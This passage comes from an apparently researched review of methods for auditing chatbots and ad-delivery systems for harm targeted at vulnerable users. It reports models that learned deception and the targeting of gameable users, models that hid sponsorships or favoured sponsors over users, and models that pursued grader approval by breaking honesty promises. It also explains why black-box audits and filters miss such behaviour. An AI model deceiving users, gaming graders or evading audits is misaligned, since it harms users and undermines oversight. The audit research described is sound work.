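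A simplified example shows why training for approval can lead a chatbot to target gameable users even if they are only 2% of all users. Suppose they approve only of harmful replies and everybody else approves only of good advice. A chatbot that always gives good advice gets 98% approval, and one that always gives harmful replies gets 2%. A chatbot that gives each group the replies it approves of gets 100%, so training keeps rewarding the chatbot for distinguishing between the groups until it targets the 2%.

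### Repairs that missed the target

Williams and colleagues tried two fixes. They first mixed standard safety examples into the training, but this did little to reduce the harm even when the examples made up 75% of the data. They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations it judged harmful before the chatbot could learn from them. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the chatbot stopped inventing bookings and instead learned to use deception to steer users away from booking. The filter was worse at catching this.

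Standard tests also missed the problem. The researchers ran public benchmarks for toxic language and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them). The chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model. Adding safety examples to the training improved the scores, but the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations remained.

An outside audit that samples users at random could easily miss it too. If 2% of users are gameable, a sample of 100 has a 13% chance of including none of them. A larger sample would include some, but the average would still show good advice 98% of the time. The auditor has to know which people to look at, as with ads that reach people with gambling problems.

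The experiment was artificial in ways that probably made targeting easier. Simulated users rated the replies, and the researchers decided what those users would reward. The chatbot could read each user's traits in a short background, whereas real people reveal theirs gradually, if at all. Every user in the therapy conversations wanted to do something harmful, and each conversation lasted only one exchange. The models were also small by today's standards, although the harm also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. The study shows that training on approval can produce targeted harm without anyone asking for it, but it does not show that any chatbot on the market behaves this way.

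Experiments with real people by Wen and colleagues lend some support to the work of Williams and colleagues. Training on evaluators' ratings taught models to mislead the evaluators about factual and coding questions. The models had no information about individual evaluators, so they could learn only tricks that worked on people in general.

### Competing for sales and votes

A company can also train a model to win customers. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who chose between pairs of messages. The models learned from the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a second version, they also learned to predict the audience's reasons.

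The training worked modestly. In a check with real people, the trained Llama model's product descriptions beat the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). But the messages became less honest, even though the researchers had told the models to stick to the truth. One pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product information didn't mention silicone. The table shows the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged for the second version of the training.

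| Messages | Problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches, Llama | Misrepresents the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Election messages, Llama | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media posts, Qwen | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media posts, Llama | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou made 20 such comparisons across both models and both kinds of training, and the problem grew in 18 of them. Both exceptions were for disinformation in Llama's social media posts.

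The paper's headline figures make the effect look larger and neater than it is. It reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of the training. The version that raised sales by 6.3% raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. The 14% is the relative rise from 2.3% to 2.6% in the table. If each model wrote one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, that is about 23 misleading pitches before training and 27 after, a difference that chance could easily produce. The rise in disinformation in Qwen's posts, from about 17 to 49, is much too large to be explained by chance.

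The harm El and Zou found is emergent, since they asked only for persuasive messages and got false ones. But it isn't targeted, because everyone in the audience saw the same messages. Targeting would require a model that also has information about each reader, as the therapy chatbot did.

### Paired prompts

The paired-ad design carries over to chatbots most directly. An auditor sends a chatbot two prompts that differ in one chosen respect, such as the user's job or the name of a sponsor, many times each. Nobody else is bidding, so the auditor doesn't have to rule out competition as the cause of any difference in the responses.

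*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used paired prompts to test 23 models on a conflict between the user and a sponsor. Each model acted as a travel company's booking assistant. Its system prompt, the company's instructions that users don't see, suggested favoring flights from airlines that paid the company commission. The model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at little more than half the price. The researchers picked the sponsors at random each time, so a preference for a particular airline couldn't explain the results.

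Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. In another test, users asked to book a flight that wasn't sponsored. When models brought up a sponsored alternative, they did not disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, and they hid the alternative's price 21% of the time.

The prompts also varied the user's apparent wealth, mainly through occupation. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of privileged users and 49% of disadvantaged ones. This may spare poorer users an expense that would hurt them more, but it still gives richer users worse advice. In the booking test, some models treated poorer users worse. When Qwen-3 Next and Llama-4 Maverick reasoned before answering, they brought up the sponsored flight with more than half of disadvantaged users and 31%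 of privileged ones.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the main tests on 12 models, including two from the original study. The ten new models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1%.

The replication's most alarming result concerns payday loans. Maier and colleagues told models to promote three payday lenders, then had a user describe money troubles. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the ten other models did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers counted any reply that mentioned one of the lenders or a payday loan as a promotion, even if it was a warning. After reading 30 replies, they estimated the overcount at below 2%, but a sample that small can't rule out one several times larger.

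### What the prompt asked for

The models in the loan test followed instructions in their prompt. That is a failure of safety training, but the behavior isn't emergent, and it resembles an advertiser's targeting more than a platform's delivery. The same is true of most sponsorship tests. Wu and colleagues gave their models more freedom by only encouraging them to favor the sponsor, but the company's preference was still in the prompt.

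No instruction called for the gap between richer and poorer users. An auditor could look for its source by removing the sponsorship sentence and running the same pairs again. If the models still recommended the expensive flight more often to surgeons than to cleaners, the gap would not depend on the sponsor. If the gap disappeared, the models would be following the sponsorship instruction more often for some users than for others.

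Simply following instructions can't explain all the other results either. When Wu and colleagues told GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini to consider only the customer's interests, both still recommended the sponsored flight, often more than 90% of the time.

Other audits have found that models favor some companies without a sponsor or anyone else asking them to. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) asked three commercial models to recommend skincare products. When the products had the same specifications, the models recommended well-known brands every time. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) cites research showing that agents, models that carry out tasks using software tools, favor some companies' tools over others that do the same job. These preferences need not come from training on approval or sales. A model may favor a famous brand simply because the text it learned from praises that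 brand more often.

*A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, 2026) is the broadest search for uninstructed bias. Alexander gave models personas that differed in race, gender identity or politics and had them make everyday decisions of the kind an agent might make for a person. The atlas lists 506 situations in which the persona made a significant difference. It shows how widely such bias can occur, but because it includes only positive results, it can't show how common the bias is. Alexander then asked 500 people which situations most deserved further review, and the size of the disparity was not the biggest influence on their choices.

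For agents, an auditor can also vary what the tools return. *Sell Me This Stock* replays 23-turn conversations about investments with eight models, once with accurate market data and once with manipulated data. In 65% to 99% of turns with the manipulated data, the agents made recommendations that didn't suit the client's stated risk tolerance. A standard quality score hardly changed, because it measured the recommendations' relevance, not their risk. The harm here came from whoever tampered with the data, rather than from the prompt or the training.

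A related design changes whom the agent works for. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) reports that Wadi and Ma did this with a shopping agent. A difference between a buyer's agent and a seller's agent would mostly reflect their instructions. Evidence of emergent harm would have to come from differences between buyers who gave the agent the same instructions.

### Simulated users with a past

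In a chatbot audit, a sock puppet is an account with a conversation history. An auditor might create two accounts and spend a week chatting about the same things from each, except that on one the auditor mentions losing money on bets. The auditor then asks from both accounts how to earn some extra cash before the weekend. If the chatbot stores memories of earlier conversations, it can answer the same question differently. Williams and colleagues ran a similar test on a small scale, giving their trained chatbot two users who differed only in character.

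Most simulated users so far have had no history. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations with five models for *Spontaneous Persuasion*. They took questions from four Reddit forums and had a language model continue each conversation as the user, in one of 15 styles, such as venting or arguing. They then looked for 40 persuasion techniques in the five models' replies.

Even without instructions to persuade, the models used at least one persuasion technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, compared with 63% of popular human replies to the same Reddit posts. The most common technique was an appeal to logic, so even an ordinary explanation with reasons would count. The audit didn't measure whether anybody changed their mind or came to harm.

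The audit's comparisons between users are more informative. The mix of techniques was much the same for all 15 styles, though users who were venting got somewhat more encouragement. The topic mattered more. Encouragement appeared in 53% of replies about mental health, compared with 20% overall. Encouragement could help a person in distress or reinforce a bad plan, and the counts don't distinguish between the two. The styles also described how users wrote rather than how vulnerable they were, so the audit was not designed to find the kind of targeting that the therapy chatbot learned.

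Auditors can also use simulated users to find out what an agent gives away about the person it serves. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, argue that sellers can work out how much a buyer is willing to pay from how the agent describes the buyer, even if it never mentions a price. An auditor could test this by giving two agents the same shopping list but different descriptions of their owners, then comparing the prices sellers offer.

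Simulated people do not reliably predict how real people react. *Selective Elicitation* describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues in which 2,012 real participants chose eBooks. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random. Many more people chose a sponsored book when a chatbot actively promoted it than when it appeared in ordinary search results. But when participants could swap their book for $1, the researchers found no significant sign that those who had talked to the chatbot valued theirs less. It is therefore unclear whether the chatbot left people worse off.

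### Donated chat logs

Chatbot users can donate their conversations much as Facebook users donated their ads. An auditor could recruit people who are trying to stop gambling and a similar group who are not, then compare how the chatbot responded to the two groups when betting came up.

Such logs would fill a gap in the other designs. Most research on chatbots' product advice has used questions that researchers wrote and sent through a programming interface, according to *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026). This can bypass the hidden instructions, stored memories and ads in the product that people use. Williams and colleagues also point out that harmful behaviors learned in training may appear only with inputs like those in the developer's training data, which outsiders don't have. If a company trains on its users' conversations, donated conversations are the closest thing to that data that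 outsiders can get.

A serious weakness of comparing chatbot logs is that users ask different questions, whereas everybody on Facebook draws from the same pool of ads. People with gambling problems may get different answers because they asked for different things. The auditor can address this by combining two designs, taking a donated message as a realistic prompt and resending it in two versions that differ only in the trait under test.

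Privacy is a bigger obstacle than it was with ads. A list of ads may suggest a person's age and sex, but a chat log may contain their medical history, their employer's secrets and details of a relative's divorce. People with the most sensitive chats are probably the least likely to donate their logs, and those may be the logs an auditor most needs.

### Ads that reach agents through their tools

An agent that searches or shops for somebody gets information from outside tools, and some of those tools return ads. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is among tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to other software. In November 2026, they examined 101,363 openly accessible MCP servers and found evidence of advertising on 579 (0.57%).

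The ads were rare but poorly labelled. Of the 6,499 ads that the researchers collected, 9% were explicitly labelled as sponsored, and nearly two-thirds had links that hid where they led. The operators of about half of the servers that returned ads inserted the ads themselves, often to earn commission on sales, so those ads were deliberate rather than emergent.

The researchers also asked many of the tools paired queries about the same topic, one with a stated wish to buy and one without. They repeated every query five times to measure how much the ads varied when the query stayed the same. They scored the overlap between two sets of ads from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Repeated queries scored 0.94, and changing only the purpose of the query lowered the overlap by 0.40, so the ads depended on what the user seemed to want.

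These queries included no information about the person asking, so they couldn't show whether some people receive worse ads. They also tested only the tool's output, not whether the agent's model passes an ad on to the user or identifies it as an ad. The tests by Wu and colleagues suggest that the model often doesn't identify it.

### Ads in ChatGPT and its rivals

OpenAI launched ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. Users could avoid them by paying for a Plus or Pro subscription, or by accepting fewer free messages a day, according to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026). Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, collected companies' own descriptions of their ads as of May 2026.

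OpenAI describes a familiar kind of auction. Advertisers pay per click or per thousand impressions, and the auction weights their bids by relevance. Relevance depends mainly on the subject and purpose of the conversation, along with the ad's text and the page it links to. Personalised ads can also draw on past chats and the user's responses to earlier ads. Labelled ads appear below ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI says they do not influence the answers.

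| Assistant | The company's account in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads appear below the answer; the whole conversation in a session can trigger them |
| Google AI Overviews | Ads from existing Google campaigns appear above, below or, in some countries, within the overview, using Google's usual auction |
| Meta AI | Conversations may help personalise ads across Meta's services; Meta's documents do not describe paid placement in the chat |
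| Perplexity | An algorithm ranks products, and advertisers can't pay to appear among related ones |
| Claude | No ads, and no influence from advertisers on answers |

These systems could skew ad delivery for the same reasons Facebook's does. For instance, they could show more loan ads to people who write about their debts. Conversations may also reveal much more about a person's troubles than a list of liked pages would.

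Nobody outside the companies appears to have tested this. Pouryousef and colleagues knew of only one audit of live chatbot ads. It confirmed that ChatGPT's ads appear below the answer, separate from the generated text, but did not examine which users receive which ads. A natural first test would use pairs of sock puppet accounts that ask the same questions after different histories.

US Senator Edward Markey has questioned seven AI companies about their advertising and introduced a bill that would ban chatbot ads aimed at minors.

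### Harder to count, easier to repeat

Facebook tells an advertiser how many men and women saw an ad. No equivalent report exists for a chatbot's ordinary answers, because no advertiser pays to have them shown. An auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot gives worse advice to older people has to simulate older people or recruit them. Auditors can search a public archive of ads, but no such archive exists for chatbot answers.

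A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so one pair of answers proves almost nothing. Wu and colleagues ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user. With 100 answers to each of two prompts, if about half the answers show the behavior being measured, a gap has to be about 14 percentage points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Repeated trials test only the auditor's wording. A different wording might produce a different gap, so an audit needs many versions of each prompt, just as paired-ad audits need several versions of each ad.

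Impressions are easy to count, but someone has to judge whether a reply is manipulative, and most auditors leave that to another language model. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked eight leading models which of two replies containing an ad was better. When the researchers swapped the order of the replies, even the most consistent models reversed about a quarter of their decisions. Small technical choices can matter even more. Maier and colleagues at first gave their judging model too little room to finish its reasoning. Its verdicts put the rate at which models recommended the sponsored flight at 4.7%, when the original study had led the researchers to expect about 65%.

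Companies also change their models often, sometimes without changing the name. GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of Maier and colleagues' trials, compared with about 71% in the original study, as they read its results. They suspect that OpenAI had updated the model between the two studies, though differences in method could also have contributed. A company can therefore truthfully respond to an audit by saying that the tested model is no longer in use.

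Models that anyone can download avoid this last problem. An auditor can keep a fixed copy and run both halves of a pair thousands of times, and a critic can repeat the test on the same model years later, though neither is possible with Facebook's ad auction. But a downloaded copy lacks the stored memories, hidden instructions and ads that a company adds to its product, so a clean result for the copy is weak evidence about the service built on it.

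## What outside tests can establish about an unstated aim

Wu and colleagues' chatbots recommended sponsored flights to richer users more often than to poorer ones, although nobody had asked for that difference. An auditor who finds something similar in a commercial product could make any of three claims about it:

- **Pattern:** the system treats one group worse than another.
- **Cause:** the system's own optimization produces the difference.
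- **Aim:** the system pursues the harm itself, and would find another way to cause it if the present way stopped working.

A harmful pattern in ad delivery does not prove that the delivery system caused it, because the pattern can come from outside the system, for example from another advertiser's targeting. Even when the system did cause the harm, that does not prove harm was the aim, since it can be a by-product of optimizing for clicks.

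### What ad audits prove

The job ads that Global Witness bought established a pattern. Paired ads, such as those Imana and colleagues bought for similar jobs, can also establish that the platform's own optimization is a cause of such a pattern.

These audits did not need to prove an aim, and the way the auction works gives little reason to suspect one. If women started clicking on mechanic ads more often than men, the auction would send the ads mostly to women once its models reflected the change, which a system that aimed to keep women out of mechanic jobs would not do.

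### The case for stopping at effects

A woman who never sees a job ad misses the same opportunity whatever the system's aim was. Imana and colleagues therefore interpret Title VII as covering the outcomes of ad delivery as well as the actions of advertisers. The cause can still affect whether the platform or the advertiser is responsible.

In the blog post *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), mathbabe, a professional algorithm auditor, goes further and argues that auditors shouldn't try to explain systems at all. The post calls explanations of algorithms "almost always nonsense" and recommends that audits test for meaningful harm instead, such as an algorithm treating Black patients badly. It argues that finding the cause is a job for the engineers who will fix it, because an auditor who did both jobs would have an incentive to find only fixable problems.

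Meta's VRS gives this view some support, since it reduced racial skew without anyone having to establish the cause. But the post's author usually works with all the available historical data on how a system treated real people, and so doesn't have to guess which inputs matter. Outsiders who audit Facebook or a chatbot rarely have such data.

### What an aim would predict

A pattern of behaviour describes only the situations someone has tested. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing program that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. The two behaviours looked the same as long as the coin was on the right. Another system seemed to detect pneumonia but had learned to recognise which hospital took the X-ray.

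Suppose a chatbot encourages gamblers to place another bet because gamblers have tended to rate such replies highly. It may have learned only to encourage gambling, or it may have learned to say whatever gets a good rating, and the conversations would look the same either way. Training it to stop encouraging bets would remove the narrow habit. But if it learned the broader one, it may start encouraging the same people to borrow money or buy risky shares, and an auditor who repeats only the gambling questions will miss the change. Williams and colleagues saw something similar when their chatbot learned a different deception after filtering stopped it from inventing bookings.

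Even the chatbot that pursues ratings doesn't aim to do harm, since it would stop encouraging gamblers if they began to dislike the encouragement. But an auditor who knew that it pursued ratings could predict where else it might do harm.

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) warn that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have biases in its underlying reasoning. The blog post replying to their paper argues that the reasoning doesn't matter as long as the system consistently passes. That is reasonable for a formula that scores similar loan applicants every year, because its past results are a good guide to its future ones. It is less convincing for a chatbot that may gain a memory, a shopping tool and millions of new users within a few months.

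### Searching for harms nobody has named

An auditor who doesn't know what harm to look for can test a chatbot on many combinations of user and topic. Comparing 50 kinds of user with a neutral user on 20 topics takes 1,000 tests. Even if the chatbot treats everyone alike, about 50 of those tests will look significant at the 5% level by chance.

If 20 of the pairings instead have a real difference and the audit detects them all, it will also raise about 49 false alarms (5% of the other 980), so about seven in ten of its findings will be wrong.

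The simplest remedy is the kind of stricter threshold that Ali and colleagues used for their job ads, known as the Bonferroni correction:

**corrected threshold = 5% / 1,000 = 0.005%**

This keeps the chance of even one false alarm to 5% at most, but a gap must be larger to count. With 100 answers to each prompt, about half of them showing the behavior, the threshold rises to about 29 percentage points, from 14 for a single test. The auditor would need about 430 answers to each prompt for a 14-point gap to count.

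A more lenient method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, allows some false alarms but limits their expected share of the findings. The auditor ranks the 1,000 p-values from smallest to largest, then finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.005%. Every result up to that rank counts as a finding. If the tests are independent, on average no more than 5% of the findings will be false, which is often good enough for a first search.

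The auditor can also check the 69 pairings that looked significant by collecting new answers for them. Only two or three of the 49 false alarms should be significant again at the 5% level. AdFisher split its data for a similar reason. With so few pairings left, the auditor may be able to collect 1,000 answers to each prompt. A gap of about 8 points would then be significant even after a Bonferroni correction for 69 tests.

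Collecting new answers doesn't expose errors that repeat. If a judging model mistakes politeness for encouragement, it will do so again in the second round, so people need to read some of the answers. Readers of the audit also need to know how many comparisons the auditor made, because 20 findings from 25 tests are much stronger evidence than 20 from 1,000.

### Deciding where to look

A good hypothesis makes most of those tests unnecessary. Complaints are an obvious source of hypotheses, especially about scams and bad advice, but a poor one for withheld opportunities, because few people complain about a job ad they never saw. Complaints also can't show how common a problem is, since nobody knows how many affected people stayed silent.

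Users often have theories about why they see certain ads, such as "I see this jewelry ad because I am a woman". Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Why am I seeing this*, built a tool that lets people without technical skills test such theories. It uses a language model to create profiles of several fictional people who differ mainly in one trait, each with a weekly schedule and browsing history. The tool loads each history into a browser, visits real websites and collects the ads. A language model then rates which kind of person each ad seems to suit.

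In a trial with 15 people, participants found links between the invented people's traits and the ads they received. This is better evidence that the tool is usable than that participants' theories are right. The invented people sometimes reflected stereotypes, and if their histories differ in several ways at once, the ads may reflect something other than the chosen trait. An auditor could still use more accounts and tighter controls to test a theory that survives this check.

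The ad audits suggest what to look for in newer systems. Somebody testing a chatbot could start by checking whether it promotes loans to people in debt, betting offers to people trying to stop gambling, or diet products to people with eating disorders. These checks would miss harms that depend on conversation, such as a chatbot discouraging a lonely person from meeting a friend. Complaints and donated chat logs are more likely to reveal those.

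### Rare users and clean results

If a chatbot harms 2% of its users, a random sample of 150 simulated users has a 95% chance of including at least one of them:

**1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95%**

On average, the sample will include three affected users, far too few to measure the effect. If one of the three receives harmful advice in a single conversation, the 95% confidence interval for the rate among affected users runs from about 1% to 91%. An auditor who wanted 100 affected users would have to simulate about 5,000 people at random, or work out who is at risk and simulate them directly. Random sampling also works only if the simulated users resemble the real ones, and outsiders may not know who the real users are.

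A null result can still put an upper limit on how often harm occurs. If 150 random users each have one conversation and none receives a harmful reply, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 2% of such conversations include one. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of conversations, so 3,000 conversations without a harmful reply would lower it to 0.1%. In a service that handles 100 million conversations a day, 0.1% would still be 100,000 conversations a day.

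That limit applies only to the version tested and to conversations like those in the sample. It does little to rule out a harm that appears only after a week of chats or in response to an unusual phrase. Queries can show that a failure exists, but Casper and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, a finite number of them can't guarantee anything about a black-box system, including that it has no failures.

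### Levels of access

Casper and colleagues distinguish the access an auditor can have to a system. The last column gives possible equivalents in ad delivery.

| Access | What the auditor can use | In ad delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Chosen inputs and the resulting outputs | Buying paired ads |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible outputs | Seeing the estimated action rate for each viewer |
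| White-box | The whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), with the ability to train it further | Examining and retraining the prediction models |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the company's own test results | Reading internal memos, or obtaining records under Article 40 |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system. Auditors can use the same methods whatever is inside the system, and can easily query an AI system repeatedly.

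Casper and colleagues explain why black-box testing may not be enough. A black-box auditor can't separate a model from the filters around it. If a filter blocks a chatbot's replies about gambling, the audit may find no problem even though the model would encourage bets without the filter. A developer who knows the tests can also change the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't solve the problem, because language models' explanations often don't match their reasoning.

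White-box access can provide evidence that a harm is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot flatters users according to their politics. Black-box tests can produce only examples of good or bad replies. With white-box access, the auditor can train a classifier to detect from the model's internal activity whether a user has revealed conservative or liberal views. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't using that information, though the classifier may have missed it. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect.

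Outside-the-box access is more useful for tracing a cause. An auditor who suspects that a few users' ratings taught a chatbot to give bad advice could check whether those ratings were in the training data. Documents could show whether the company noticed the problem and how it responded.

### A hidden aim and four teams

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) tested whether auditors could find an aim that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. The aim was to give whatever answers the model believed would be rated highly by reward models, the software that scores a language model's answers during training. Reward models can have odd biases, and those the researchers taught the model about included a bias toward recipes containing chocolate.

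An outsider who noticed the chocolate might see only a strange habit. But the model also exploited biases that its training had never rewarded it for exploiting, as long as it had learned that reward models had them. Someone who knew the model's aim could have predicted this, but someone with only a list of its known habits could not.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim. The three that could examine its weights and training data found the aim. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not find the aim.

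This result fits Casper and colleagues' argument, but the experiment was small. If one team was going to fail for reasons unrelated to access, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The successful teams also had training data that described the reward models' biases. A company's training data might contain no such clue to an aim that emerged by accident.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

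Højmark and colleagues developed a paired test for one particular aim, pleasing the grader. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers, such as a program that checks whether its code works. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that pursues high scores behaves exactly like one that does what the developer intends. The researchers therefore taught models that the two wanted different things:

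1. They described a fictional world in which the grader prefers one behavior and the developer prefers the opposite, and a second world with the preferences reversed.
2. A language model turned each description into thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. These described what each side preferred, but not how AI models behaved, so that the tested model couldn't simply copy an example.
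3. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each set of documents.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared the results.

**gap = rate of the behavior when the grader prefers it − rate when the developer prefers it**

In one task, the model had promised to be honest but could complete the work only by breaking its promise. The researchers tested copies of a version from late in the training of OpenAI's o3. The copy trained to believe that the grader rewards finishing the task broke the promise 87% of the time, while the copy trained to believe that the grader rewards honesty did so 9% of the time. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%. Further training had apparently made the model's honesty depend more on what it believed the grader would reward.

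In early trials, changing only the belief about the grader had not worked. A model taught that graders like a certain coding style could infer that users like it too, and adopt the style to serve them. Giving the grader and the developer opposite preferences rules out that explanation, much as a second ad rules out the explanation that women cost more to reach. The researchers trained the beliefs into the model instead of stating them in the prompt, partly because models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

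They also checked the method on copies of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model anyone can download, after training each copy to please a known authority. In short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time. A version trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

This is stronger evidence about an aim than conversations alone can provide, because it shows that changing the model's belief about the grader changes what the model does. However, the o3 versions came from a training run without safety training, so the figures don't describe the model that the public used. The measurements covered only programming tasks, and other differences between the documents could have favored one side. The test also can't show whether a model pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or as a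 means to something else.

This design requires auditors to train the model, which they can do with downloadable models and with those that some companies let customers train remotely. To look for harmful targeting, an auditor might teach one copy of a chatbot that graders reward long conversations with lonely users while the developer prefers short ones, and teach another copy the reverse. If only the first copy tried to keep a lonely user from leaving to meet a friend, that would suggest it was pursuing the graders' approval at the user's expense. But the auditor would have to suspect this aim beforehand.

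### Evaluators inside the companies

Casper and colleagues suggested in 2024 that auditors could examine a model at the developer's offices, without taking a copy away. They compared this with nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 experts. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that testing a model shortly before its release can come too late, since serious problems may arise while the company is using it internally.

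In October 2026, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious users. Evaluators can examine that material and publish their conclusions. They should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

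OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce the following month. The table compares three of the arrangements at the two companies.

| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access for six people | Anthropic can't veto reports but can redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with access to selected models, training data and monitoring systems | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable |
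| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, their unedited reasoning and selected internal tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on models used only inside the company |

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports the six-person team and the lack of a veto at Anthropic. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) gives the size and length of Apollo's project. All three evaluators can tell readers how redactions affected their conclusions.

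*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further restriction on Apollo Research. Apollo Research can publish information from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo Research can report the refusal.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI is not paying Transluce, and a committee of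 the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

The announced projects focus mainly on whether models deceive or work against their developers, not on whether they treat some users worse than others. Transluce's project comes closest to the question of unequal treatment, because it will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect manipulation. An outside audit could give embedded evaluators a specific pattern to trace, such as worse financial advice for people in debt. The evaluators could then compare versions of the model from different stages of training to find when the pattern appeared.

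Readers may still be unable to check what embedded evaluators find. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its main conclusions about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

Liam Byrne, the chair of a House of Commons committee, asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter of December 4, the company's head for the UK and Ireland declined to give the committee the missing information but accepted that its absence "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026). By contrast, auditors who buy paired ads or send paired prompts can publish all their inputs and results, so others can repeat the test.
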